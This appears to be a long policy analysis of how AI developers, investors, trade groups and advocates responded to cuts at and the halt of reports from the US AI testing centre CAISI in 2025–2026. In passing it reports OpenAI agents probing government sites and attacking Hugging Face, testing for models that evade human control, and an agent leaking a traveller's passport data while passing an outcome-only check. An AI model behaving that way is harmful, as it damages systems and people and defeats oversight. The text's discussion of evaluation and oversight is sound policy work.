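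A single set of national rules has advantages. A developer releases one model for the whole country, and three slightly different definitions of a reportable incident would take up lawyers' time without making anyone safer. But the Institute for Security and Technology warned that Congress could override state laws at once, while the evaluation methods, definitions and certified assessors for a federal system would take years to build. For some of that time, the country could have neither working state rules nor a working federal system. The institute noted that a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents still had no settled definition of a reportable incident after four years.

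The gap could be partial. OpenAI wanted federal law to override state laws only once the federal framework was in place, and duties copied from existing state laws, such as publishing a safety framework, could start quickly. Compulsory testing would start late. Congress could close the gap by delaying the override until CAISI could run the tests, but developers would then remain subject to the state laws for as long as Congress underfunded CAISI.

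OpenAI's position had moved a long way in fifteen months, except on state laws:

| | March 2025 submission | June 2026 blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing | Voluntary | Compulsory for the most capable models, once CAISI is ready |
| Power to block a release | None proposed | Explicitly ruled out |
| State frontier safety laws | Federal override for companies that take part | Federal override once a national framework exists |
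| Liability | Protections for companies that take part | No blanket protection for severe harms |

In both documents, OpenAI favours a single federal counterpart over many state ones. This preference helps explain its support for CAISI, though it doesn't make that support insincere. Congress would find it much harder to justify overriding state safety laws without a competent federal body to take over.

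According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Anthropic went further the following week, proposing a testing system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's regulation of civil aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The two companies agreed that the government should test frontier models but disagreed about what should happen when a model fails.

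OpenAI's best argument for letting developers decide whether to release a model is its advice to expand CAISI's duties gradually, since a small new office with a veto could make serious mistakes. But leaving that decision to developers is hard to reconcile with the blueprint's own principle that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must decide the rules. If a test showed that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, its developer would still decide whether to release it.

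### Public praise and private talks

OpenAI praised Trump's June order even though it gave the NSA the job OpenAI wanted CAISI to have. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the order "gets the balance right", according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). OpenAI's announcement of its blueprint, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), called the order "another important step forward".

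Lehane was franker, telling Politico that OpenAI was pleased with the order but would try to persuade Trump to hand the evaluation process to CAISI, which had the "sophisticated testing" for it. He also worried that developers wouldn't know when a model had become capable enough to attract the NSA's attention. This was the closest OpenAI came to a public objection in 2026, but the disagreement was about who should do the testing, and he gave the interview before the halt was public.

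In the Wall Street Journal's report of the halt, carried by the Hindustan Times, unnamed sources said that companies including OpenAI had talked to administration officials about CAISI's importance and about "preserving its power". The story names no other company and gives no date for the talks. Altman had been at the White House on 3 June, so they may have taken place before officials told CAISI to stop publishing. The talks are decent evidence that OpenAI wanted CAISI to keep its authority, but they don't show that it asked for the public reports to continue. If it did, it failed, because the centre was still not publishing in November.

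OpenAI had a commercial as well as a public-spirited reason to prefer CAISI. It had worked with the centre since 2024 and knew what its testers looked for. Analysts cited in the same story thought developers might have to change their release plans if security officials could judge a model risky and delay it. David Sacks warned that overzealous testing could hinder innovation, whoever ran it.

Anthropic also continued its support. Its *Policy* page, which links to an essay from June 2026, says the company has advocated "well-funded teams" inside NIST and already gives CAISI its models before release. The page calls for sustained investment in evaluators and does not mention the halt. Microsoft had announced its own agreement with CAISI in May, in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, and planned to develop shared methods and datasets with NIST for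 finding out how AI systems fail. The White House had the government's announcement of that agreement taken down soon afterwards, and Microsoft is not known to have commented.

In September Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its new Astra model for government review, and called the process "productive". According to CBS News, he told Axios that working closely with "the safety institutes in the U.S., the U.K. and elsewhere" would become more important as models improved. By then the American centre had published nothing for about three months. CBS noted that neither the companies nor the government had to release the results of such reviews or disclose that they had taken place.

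### Why the criticism was muted

None of the six companies has explained why it did not object, so any explanation has to be tested against what they did. Four explanations are plausible, and different ones can apply to different companies at different times.

Anthropic had the most obvious reason to fear retaliation. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk" after it refused to loosen its limits on using its models in autonomous weapons. Tom's Hardware reported that Hegseth and Trump set out a six-month phase-out of Anthropic's tools across the government, and that a federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian". In April the White House removed Collin Burns, who had given up his shares in Anthropic to run CAISI. On 12 June, Commerce made the company suspend foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published the essay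 *Policy on the AI Exponential* the day before, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026).

Any company would have learned from this that a quarrel with the administration could be very expensive. But the dispute began over weapons, and nobody has shown that the administration punished Anthropic for defending a safety programme. The timing of the June restriction doesn't establish a motive either, because officials probably needed more than a day to prepare it and had been worried for weeks about what Anthropic's models could do to computer networks.

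Anthropic also kept speaking out despite its treatment, and in the middle of the dispute it proposed a government veto over releases. In September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slowdown in AI development, while Trump said the country was not going to be "putting on brakes", according to an Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The companies were willing to contradict the President on the central question of AI policy, so they were not simply too frightened to speak. They may have been more careful about criticising a specific official's decision. A general proposal lets officials change course without admitting a mistake, whereas objecting to the halt would have meant accusing Sean Cairncross of making one.

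**Dependence on government** fits the pattern of statements better. The companies' submissions of March 2025 were largely requests for help. Anthropic wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, faster permits and tighter export controls. OpenAI wanted relief from state laws and the freedom to train on copyrighted material. Google and Microsoft wanted faster permits, and Google also asked for looser export rules for cloud companies and easier federal procurement. A company making such requests has good reason to phrase its support for an agency as one more constructive suggestion. Dependence is difficult to separate from fear, because the government could also delay the permits these companies want.

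A preference for light rules would explain Google's position fairly well. In its submission, Google complained that AI policy had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" and warned against disclosure rules that would expose trade secrets, Lima-Strong reported. A company with those views might not miss published test results. But OpenAI and Anthropic asked for a stronger testing centre and, in 2026, for compulsory tests, when companies that preferred light rules would be expected to oppose both. Such a preference could still partly explain OpenAI's position, since a civilian tester without a veto is a lighter form of oversight than a secret process run by the NSA, but it cannot explain Anthropic's.

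The companies may also have thought that little had been lost. In 2025 they would have been largely right, because the March dismissals apparently spared NIST's technical staff and the renamed centre went on testing models under voluntary agreements. The 2026 halt did more damage, but mainly to outsiders, since CAISI could still give a company its results in private. A developer whose model had done badly might have been relieved by the halt.

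This last explanation and developers' dependence on the government seem to account for most of the muted response. If so, developers' silence is a poor guide to how much harm a cut does, since they can lose very little from a decision that leaves everyone else uninformed.

### Embedded evaluators and shared standards

On 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of each other, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei had started it with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposed, among other things, that developers have embedded evaluators, who come from outside organisations but work inside the company. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to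 slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026).

CAISI typically receives a model shortly before its release. An evaluator embedded in the company could do what CAISI usually cannot: watch a model during training, examine one that the company uses internally and never releases, and check whether staff follow the company's own safety rules. OpenAI's blueprint had identified internal use as a gap in pre-release testing.

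However, evaluators' access would depend on a promise that the company could narrow or withdraw. How much this matters will depend on the terms, especially who chooses and pays the evaluators and whether they may publish without the company's consent. Even with full access, evaluators who could not publish would leave the public no better informed than it has been since CAISI's reports stopped.

The companies also privately discussed creating a new safety body of their own while their leaders publicly called for a slowdown, according to International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast Discussed Creating a New* (2026).

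OpenAI later proposed shared standards that would require all frontier developers to show they had adequate safeguards before their models passed a set level of capability. The company complained that it was making consequential safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". It had paused training in September, which put it at a disadvantage to any rival that kept going.

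For the thresholds, OpenAI suggested using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words (strictly, tokens) that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then:

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n )

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and the results are hard to dispute if everyone uses the same text, keeps it out of the training data and adjusts for differences in how models split words into tokens.

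But perplexity does not directly measure danger. Two models with the same score can differ greatly in what they can do, because of later training or because one has better tools. Better tools had made a difference in the 2024 biology tests of Claude. A developer could use a perplexity threshold to decide when to examine a model more closely, but someone would still have to test whether the model can, for example, break into a network or correct a laboratory protocol.

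### The White House accord

Trump and six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Of the six developers in the table, only Microsoft did not sign. The accord is not legally enforceable, but it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

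Unlike a pre-deployment evaluation, an audit under the accord can establish whether a company followed its own procedures, such as running the tests it said it would run and fixing the problems they found. It doesn't show whether the tests were any good, so a developer could follow weak procedures perfectly, get a clean audit and release a dangerous model. OpenAI's blueprint includes a yearly independent audit and a separate CAISI evaluation of each major model.

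The companies' statements are the best evidence that these arrangements can't replace government testing. Microsoft said the expertise needed to test for national security risks is "uniquely held" by bodies like CAISI, its British counterpart and the agencies they work with. OpenAI wrote that no private company could replicate the government's access to classified intelligence or its knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear defence. Outside evaluators may well be as good as CAISI at testing whether an agent follows malicious instructions, which requires no classified information, but to test for weapons risks they would have to rely on public information.

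Checks that the companies arrange for themselves also suffer from a lack of trust. Olson (2026) wrote in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people really trusted the industry, or the safety advocates who came from deep inside it. A government tester has some independence from the companies, but CAISI's experience in 2026 shows that it also needs independence from the White House.

The new arrangements are therefore useful additions, particularly embedded evaluators, who could examine a model in the months before it reaches the government. The arrangements would replace CAISI's public reports only if the evaluators and auditors published their findings.

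### Employees' own statements

Employees of AI companies were blunter than their employers. In July 2026, a few weeks after the halt, more than 1,000 of them signed a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted by CBS News. Such tools would make it possible to slow the process in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors.

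The signatories expressed their own views, so the statement does not change any company's grade in the table. They also asked for new international work, not for the reversal of a cut. Their request partly overlaps with the centre's troubles, because a government can't pace what it can't measure, and OpenAI had wanted CAISI to develop these measurements. But someone could sign the statement and still prefer a new body to do this work.

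The employees made their request two months before the chief executives endorsed a slower pace. The request may have made it easier for the executives to speak, but they also had their own reasons, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that July and other incidents had followed.

Other employees spoke as individuals. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, publicly agreed. To people with such worries, CAISI's publishing policy may have seemed too small a matter to mention. This is a more likely reason for their silence on it than fear, since Hubinger was willing to speak publicly about this danger from his employer's product.

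## How investors and trade associations responded

Trade associations came closer than the developers to objecting in public. In March 2025, a week after the dismissals at NIST, a coalition including four of them warned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick against shrinking the agency. Venture capitalists mostly argued for lighter oversight. One firm, Andreessen Horowitz, also suggested a federal office to test AI for national security risks, as part of a plan that would limit state rules.

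### David Sacks

David Sacks is a venture capitalist who became Trump's AI and cryptocurrency adviser, or "czar". He still held that post in January 2026, according to *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* (Bove, 2026). By June news outlets were calling him the former czar, although the Hindustan Times still counted him among the White House's AI advisers. In October he joined the work of the Super Intelligence Force from outside the government. He has therefore had influence over federal testing both as an official and as an investor, and it is hard to tell which role he was speaking in at any given time.

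Unnamed sources said he had warned that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment, and he made much the same argument himself on television. On the Monday after Trump signed the June 2026 order, he said that an "FDA for AI" could make America lose the race with China, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He said that "every month counts" because, by his estimate, America leads by six to nine months.

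If his figures are right, a review that delayed a release by the full 30 days would use up between a ninth and a sixth of the lead. The 90 days in the May draft would have used up between a third and a half. That is a serious loss, but the calculation overstates it, because a developer can keep training its next model, and use the finished one internally, while the government examines it. The delays also don't accumulate from one model to the next. If every release comes a month late, the public stays one month behind where it would have been.

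Sacks has a stronger case against the restrictions the administration imposed that summer on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, because none of those restrictions was a voluntary test with a fixed length. He wrote on X that the country would depart from Trump's pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

In July Sacks found support for his view in Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot AI. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that the model outranked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular text ranking at roughly 40% lower cost, and that Moonshot planned to release its weights. "Permissionless innovation is how America won the internet," Sacks wrote. The ranking is decent evidence that Chinese developers were close behind at producing answers users like,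 but it doesn't show that testing had slowed American developers. A strong Chinese model that anyone can download is also a reason to want more government testers, because nobody can recall it if it turns out to be dangerous.

It is unclear how much Sacks changed the June order. *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, repeats a rumour that he urged Trump not to sign the May draft, which included a 90-day testing period. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* quotes Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, calling the final order "a significant loss for the Sacks/accelerationist wing", which wants faster AI development with few restrictions. But *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, concluded that the accelerationists were still in charge.

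Ball compared the order with his expectation that Trump would drop far more of the draft, while CSIS compared it with the licensing regime that some officials had considered. If the rumour is true, Sacks got the review period cut by two-thirds, but the review itself remained.

In these statements, nobody asked for CAISI to lose staff or stop publishing. Sacks objected to delay, but a report on a model that is already public doesn't delay anyone, so his argument doesn't support the halt in publication, whatever he thought of it.

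### Andreessen Horowitz

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and lobbies on behalf of what it calls "Little Tech". It was hostile to Biden's 2023 order almost from the start. Within days of the signing, general partner Martin Casado joined AI researchers in a letter to Biden about possible restrictions on open-source AI, according to *Open Source AI* (McNamara, 2023). That December, he told a Senate forum that warnings of human extinction came with little or no data and could lead to misguided regulation (*Written Statement of Martin Casado*, 2023).

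Ben Horowitz, the firm's co-founder, said parts of the order, including its approach to open-source software, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in D.C* (2024). He meant that large companies had shaped the rules to keep out smaller rivals. The complaint doesn't fit the order's reporting requirement well, because few if any startups could afford to train a model above the reporting threshold. It makes more sense as a worry about future rules, since a limit on releasing model weights would have hurt startups that build on other people's models.

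Casado also fought SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of large models to test them for safety. Fortune (2024) described him as particularly forceful among the venture capitalists who opposed it. So the firm had resisted both federal reporting requirements and state-mandated testing before Trump took office.

The firm published its recommendations for the AI Action Plan on 14 March 2025, 11 days after the NIST dismissals. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) argued in *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* that the government should punish harmful uses of AI and leave model development alone. Their summary mentions neither the AI Safety Institute nor the dismissals, but it proposes a new federal body, a National AI Competitiveness Institute, to give startups and researchers computing power, data and evaluation tools.

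a16z's *A Policy Blueprint for US Investment in AI Talent and Infrastructure* suggests putting that institute in NIST, which could have made NIST larger. However, the institute would do a different job from the testing centre. A startup could use its tools to check its own model, but nobody in government would be checking the most capable models for dangerous abilities.

a16z came much closer to supporting such checks in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, published after California passed a law on frontier models in September 2025. As "one option", it suggests that Congress direct a technical federal office to identify, test and benchmark capabilities that matter to national security. Its examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and a model's ability to evade human control. CAISI already fitted this description fairly well, though the roadmap doesn't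 name it. The second example goes further than Lutnick's 2025 mandate, which doesn't mention loss of control.

Under Andreessen Horowitz's proposal, Congress would take the lead on rules for developing models, while states would enforce their own laws against harmful uses such as fraud, discrimination and harm to children. California could prosecute someone who used a model to commit fraud, but it would no longer be the main source of rules for the company that built the model. As in OpenAI's blueprint, a federal testing office would make it easier to justify overriding state rules. But OpenAI wants compulsory tests, while Andreessen Horowitz proposes only that the government build the ability to measure models.

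I have two doubts about the roadmap. The first is that it doesn't include test results among the things developers would disclose, so the public would learn what the federal office had found only if the office published it. Developers would disclose who built a model, when they released it, the period its training data covers, its intended uses, the inputs, outputs and languages it supports, and its terms of service or licence.

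The second concerns cyberattacks, where the firm argues that AI "does not create net-new incremental risk" because it helps attackers and defenders alike. But the same tool can help one side more than the other, since an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw and a small water utility may take months to install a patch. The testing office that the roadmap proposes could usefully test whether a particular model helps attackers more.

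### Other investors

Before the cuts, the venture capital firms A.Capital and SV Angel signed an October 2024 letter asking Congress to establish the institute in law. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) organised the letter (ITI and ARI, 2024). Andreessen Horowitz did not sign it. Neither A.Capital nor SV Angel signed the March 2025 letter about NIST.

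Pension funds and large asset managers have a different interest from venture capitalists, because they own small stakes in most big companies and would lose money if one company's model damaged the others. None of them signed the October letter or the letters on NIST's AI work that associations sent to Lutnick in 2025 and 2026. Technology groups organised those letters, and large shareholders usually press companies through votes and private meetings, so the missing signatures aren't evidence of approval or indifference. A shareholder proposal would also be an awkward way to respond to a federal cut, because shareholders can use one to ask a company's board to report on its safety tests or lobbying, but not to restore a government programme.

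### The associations' letters

Trade associations publicly supported NIST's AI work well before the cuts. In April 2024 BSA, which represents business software companies, joined four nonprofits in leading a letter on NIST's budget, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024). Later that year more than 45 organisations asked for a permanent AI Safety Institute, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*. The October letter followed, with 66 signatories including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

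After the dismissals, the associations wrote to Lutnick instead of Congress. *Industry coalition urges Commerce Secretary Lutnick to prioritize funding NIST cyber efforts* (Friedman, 2025) reported a letter about cybersecurity on 7 March. i2Coalition's letter on AI, *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025), followed three days later. In 2026 ten associations wrote about the AI Risk Management Framework, according to BSA's *Industry Groups* (2026).

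| Date | Main signatories | Request |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2024 | BSA, four nonprofits and others, more than 80 in all | That Congress fully fund NIST's request for AI work in fiscal 2025 |
| 21 October 2024 | ITI, BSA, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), TechNet, five frontier developers and others, 66 in all | That Congress authorise and resource the AI Safety Institute before the end of its term |
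| Early March 2025 | ITI and several cybersecurity groups | That Lutnick keep funding NIST's cybersecurity work |
| 10 March 2025 | SIIA, TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the Internet Infrastructure Coalition and four other groups | That Lutnick keep NIST's "vital role" in AI |
| 12 February 2026 | ITI, BSA, SIIA, TechNet, the American Bankers Association and five others | That Lutnick preserve the risk framework's "core structure and functions" |

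The letter of 10 March 2025 came closest to a public objection. The signatories warned that "downsizing NIST or eliminating these initiatives" would affect the American AI industry's ability to lead. But they wrote as if the administration were still considering changes, and did not mention the AI Safety Institute or the 73 people dismissed the week before. They named the risk framework and a 2019 plan for technical standards, and credited the first Trump administration with starting NIST's work on AI. They also accepted a shift towards a "security-focused approach", which is roughly what Lutnick announced in June when he renamed the institute.

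Only four of the eight signatories were associations of companies, so FedScoop's *NIST cuts would put US behind AI eightball* was a little generous in calling them top tech trade associations. The others were Engine, which represents startups; a think tank's centre on data; and two advocacy groups, ARI and the Center for AI Policy. ITI and BSA had both signed the October letter but did not sign this one. ITI had also signed the cybersecurity letter.

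The 2026 letter was more specific about what its signatories wanted to keep. The associations expected "targeted modifications" and did not object to the deletions that Trump's action plan had ordered. Lutnick could have made all of these deletions and still done what they asked. Lobbyists told Axios (*Industry urges Lutnick to keep AI risk framework*, 2026) that companies had spent time and money on following the framework, and that a broad rewrite could disrupt this work and prompt states to write their own versions. BSA's announcement of the letter doesn't mention CAISI or NIST's staff.

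After the halt to CAISI's publications became public that June, ITI backed new legislation for the centre. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act* lists ITI as one of two endorsers. The endorsement is public support for the centre, but not an objection to the halt.

In November 2026, 35 business associations asked Congress to extend a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Associations seem able to organise widely when companies have something concrete to lose, in this case protection from lawsuits over the information they share. The bill they supported would also require the government to remain able to share threat information in real time. That work requires staff, so the request has some bearing on CISA's staff losses, although MeriTalk's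 account of the letter doesn't mention them.

CCIA's priority that month was a single national set of AI rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that another industry group, Chamber of Progress, asked the incoming Congress to set AI safety standards.

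### Who spoke for the "tech industry"

In late February 2025, before any of the letters to Lutnick, The Hill published *Potential cuts at AI Safety Institute stoke concerns in tech industry*. The article attributes the concerns to "some in the technology space" and to "technology experts". The first person it quotes is Jason Corso, whom it identifies as a professor at the University of Michigan. Fortune (2025) quoted critics from the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Center for AI Policy, both advocacy groups.

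These people had good reason to worry, but their comments are poor evidence of what companies thought. The headline was closer to the truth two weeks later, after the associations had written to Lutnick. Even then, the industry said it was worried about NIST as a whole, and the letter on AI left out the institute named in the headline.

### Why associations speak when members do not

A shared letter gives each company some protection. Lutnick could punish a single developer that criticised him, but it would be much harder to punish every member of SIIA or TechNet, and he couldn't easily tell which of them had wanted the letter. This may explain why five frontier developers signed the October 2024 request but none signed the March 2025 one.

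The difference may have other explanations. The October letter asked leaders of Congress for something new, so signing it didn't mean criticising anyone. Its organisers had also been gathering support for months, while the March letter came less than three weeks after the first reports of cuts.

Associations also defend what most of their members use. Banks, carmakers and cable companies rely on the risk framework, but only a handful of developers submit models to the testing centre. This is probably why the associations wrote to Lutnick about NIST and its framework but did not mention the centre. The wording was probably mild because a letter has to be acceptable to every organisation that signs it. An association's letter is weak evidence of any one member's position. Google or OpenAI may have asked for the letter, or may simply not have objected to it.

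## How civil society, researchers and legislators responded

Unlike the frontier developers, advocacy groups and researchers criticised specific cuts on the record. They began in February 2025 by objecting to expected dismissals, most of which never happened. In 2026 they were mainly concerned about the testing centre's independence and the secrecy of the government's new testing framework.

### The warnings of February 2025

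The Center for AI Policy, which worked on catastrophic risks from AI, responded on 19 February 2025, the day news broke of roughly 500 planned dismissals at NIST. In *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025), its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued that most of NIST's experts on these risks had only recently left the private sector, so a cut aimed at new staff would fall on the people best able to recognise when AI was adding to nuclear and biological dangers.

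He asked senior officials to exempt NIST's AI experts from the cuts. He also asked Lutnick, whom the Senate had just confirmed, to explain publicly how he would protect their work. He made a further appeal to Elon Musk, who had bid $97 billion for OpenAI the week before and said he wanted to make it "safety-focused" again.

Other critics focused on competition. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Meyer that eliminating the institute would not make American AI companies more competitive. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called cutting costs at NIST "a gift to China".

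The Commerce Department dismissed 73 people at NIST but apparently kept all the technical staff. This was largely what Green-Lowe had wanted, although nothing suggests that his statement was the reason. Neither his fear that the country would lose its "eyes and ears" nor Meyer's judgement that the institute seemed "effectively done for" proved correct that year. The centre had completed more than 40 model assessments by May 2026. Givens's warning remains untested because nobody eliminated the institute.

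Green-Lowe qualified his statement with "if confirmed", but he was less careful when he called the institute "the only office protecting us against catastrophe", since specialists from the National Security Agency and other agencies had helped with its tests.

Frazier argued that the dismissals would damage Trump's own aims for AI. The government was already short of specialists. Biden's administration had planned to hire more than 500 in a year, and had reported 250 hires by October 2024. In response to the argument that the layoffs could speed up AI development by removing cautious staff, Frazier said that NIST mostly carries out policies that others set, so the administration would lose technical help without gaining more control over priorities.

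He suggested watching whether states regulated AI faster, where the dismissed experts went, and how Congress reacted. The pace of state regulation is a poor test, because states had already introduced hundreds of AI bills by mid-March and did not need the dismissals to prompt them. Tracking where the experts went assumed that the dismissals had caused an exodus of AI experts, which they had not. Congress rejected most of the cuts that Trump later proposed for NIST.

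Frazier's main argument has held up better, because the administration came to agree with it. In April 2026 the administration asked Congress for 34 new posts at the testing centre, including some for AI evaluation scientists.

### The argument about independence

By November 2026 the centre had lost two directors and stopped publishing. The Associated Press reported that its officials had been asked to answer informally to a White House office, and described the centre as "an independent division" of the Commerce Department. That description overstates the centre's independence, since it has always answered to the Commerce Secretary. Critics of the request were defending a habit of leaving technical judgements to technical staff, rather than any formal independence.

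Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objected that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter for the executive to settle privately, and was neglecting consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He wanted officials to explain their decisions in public.

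Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked what government testing was for if the largest companies were also setting up internal evaluations and hiring outside evaluators. The administration has not answered, so Koepke's complaint about an "unclear mission" seems fair. One possible answer is that only the government can test models against classified knowledge of weapons.

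Some critics feared that officials would alter the centre's findings or mute them in deference to the technology industry. There is good evidence of political control, because officials reportedly muted the findings by ordering a halt to publication in June 2026, months before the new reporting arrangement became public. There is no evidence that they altered any findings. Deference to industry doesn't explain the halt well, because OpenAI had lobbied for the centre and the officials behind the halt reportedly wanted security agencies to have more say.

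Other people told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. Neither had come by early December, but a month is too short to judge. The administration requested a larger budget in April, so that request can't be a result of the new arrangement. The White House reorganised its cyber policy in late November and met the signatories of its safety accord in December, but news accounts described no role for the centre in either.

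Britain shows that an AI institute can work well with close ties to the rest of government. The UK AI Security Institute's chief technology officer advises the Prime Minister, and Transformer reported that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in 2025. Developers' published documents still list the vulnerabilities it finds. Informal contact with the White House is much riskier for an American centre with no permanent director and no public reports.

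Sayash Kapoor, who is joining the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents behave, a problem that independence alone would not solve. Older methods check only the result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. An agent could pass that check even if it had sent the traveller's passport details to the wrong website while booking. Testers have to read every step the agent took, which requires more staff time or software that can do it reliably.

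### The case against the centre

The centre's sceptics have published less than its defenders, but they have some good arguments.

The charge that a small American unit duplicates others' work is stronger than it was in 2024. Developers test their own models, the NSA now decides which models count as covered, and the better-staffed UK AI Security Institute tests many of the same models. However, a foreign institute is a poor substitute for a national one when tests use American secrets.

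The centre also has close ties to the companies it tests. It needs their permission to see unreleased models, it has recruited from OpenAI and Anthropic, and its mandate includes helping American industry. Without public reports, outsiders cannot check whether it is still as frank about the companies' models as it was in 2024.

Some critics think AI testers concentrate too much on catastrophic risks. Toh's complaint was about the administration's approach in general, but it also applies to the centre, which published no model evaluations covering discrimination in hiring or lending, even under Biden. A civil rights group could therefore object to the cuts on principle but lose little that it used. Still, a unit with $10 million has to choose what to test, and dangerous capabilities are a sensible choice for one with access to classified expertise.

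Lutnick and David Sacks worried most about overregulation. Their side's best example came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two models, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). The centre had apparently tested Anthropic's technology days earlier, so a developer might well fear that a voluntary test could lead to a ban. But the bureau used export-control powers that the centre doesn't have. Closing the centre would leave those powers in place and remove a source of evidence about when to use them.

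### The suit over the testing framework

Two weeks after Trump signed the June order, Merve Hickok criticised its secrecy in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026). She accepted that classifying the cyber benchmarks would stop adversaries from learning which attacks the government could detect. But she objected that the order required no unclassified summary for Congress, gave the Government Accountability Office no role, and left outsiders unable to get the criteria or results through freedom-of-information requests. Developers without security clearance might not even learn how their own models had scored.

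On 7 August the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sent freedom-of-information requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security. It asked for the framework's text, the participants, the terms of participation and the legal authority for it. It requested the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the White House launched in July to coordinate the repair of software flaws. NIST was not among the agencies, so the requests concern the testing centre only indirectly, although the framework's text might show what part the centre plays.

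Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. The ordinary limit of 20 working days had not run out, but agencies have only ten days to decide whether to expedite a request, and none had agreed to do so. The group's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) quotes the only substantive reply, in which the cyber director's office said it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources". The group asked the court to order the agencies to search for the records by 15 September, and to release them or give reasons for withholding them by 30 September.

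It argued that the matter was urgent partly because new models were being released so quickly, and each would pass through a review that outsiders could not examine. It also compared the government with the private sector. Within about six weeks of the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report and the research groups METR and Redwood Research had published their own analysis, while the government had not said whether its framework tested for that kind of failure.

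The group overstated some of its case when Allen (2026) wrote on its behalf, in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release their products. The June order lets developers skip the review and release a model whenever they like. The description fits the export controls on Anthropic much better, and it may also fit OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

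The White House held that some of the tests might contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Protect Democracy had said in its complaint that it was not asking for the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report in which the group narrowed its request to four categories of records. On 30 October the government refused to release any records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* described this as a refusal despite the September agreement. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the joint report as settling what the agencies would look for, without committing them to release it.

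Bot Mutiny, a small outlet, read the government's letter and its index of the 30 withheld records, which come to 60 pages:

| Withheld records | Pages | Date | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cyber information, and privilege |
| Draft executive order on AI security, listed as the record on legal authority | 7 | 24 May 2026 | Privilege |
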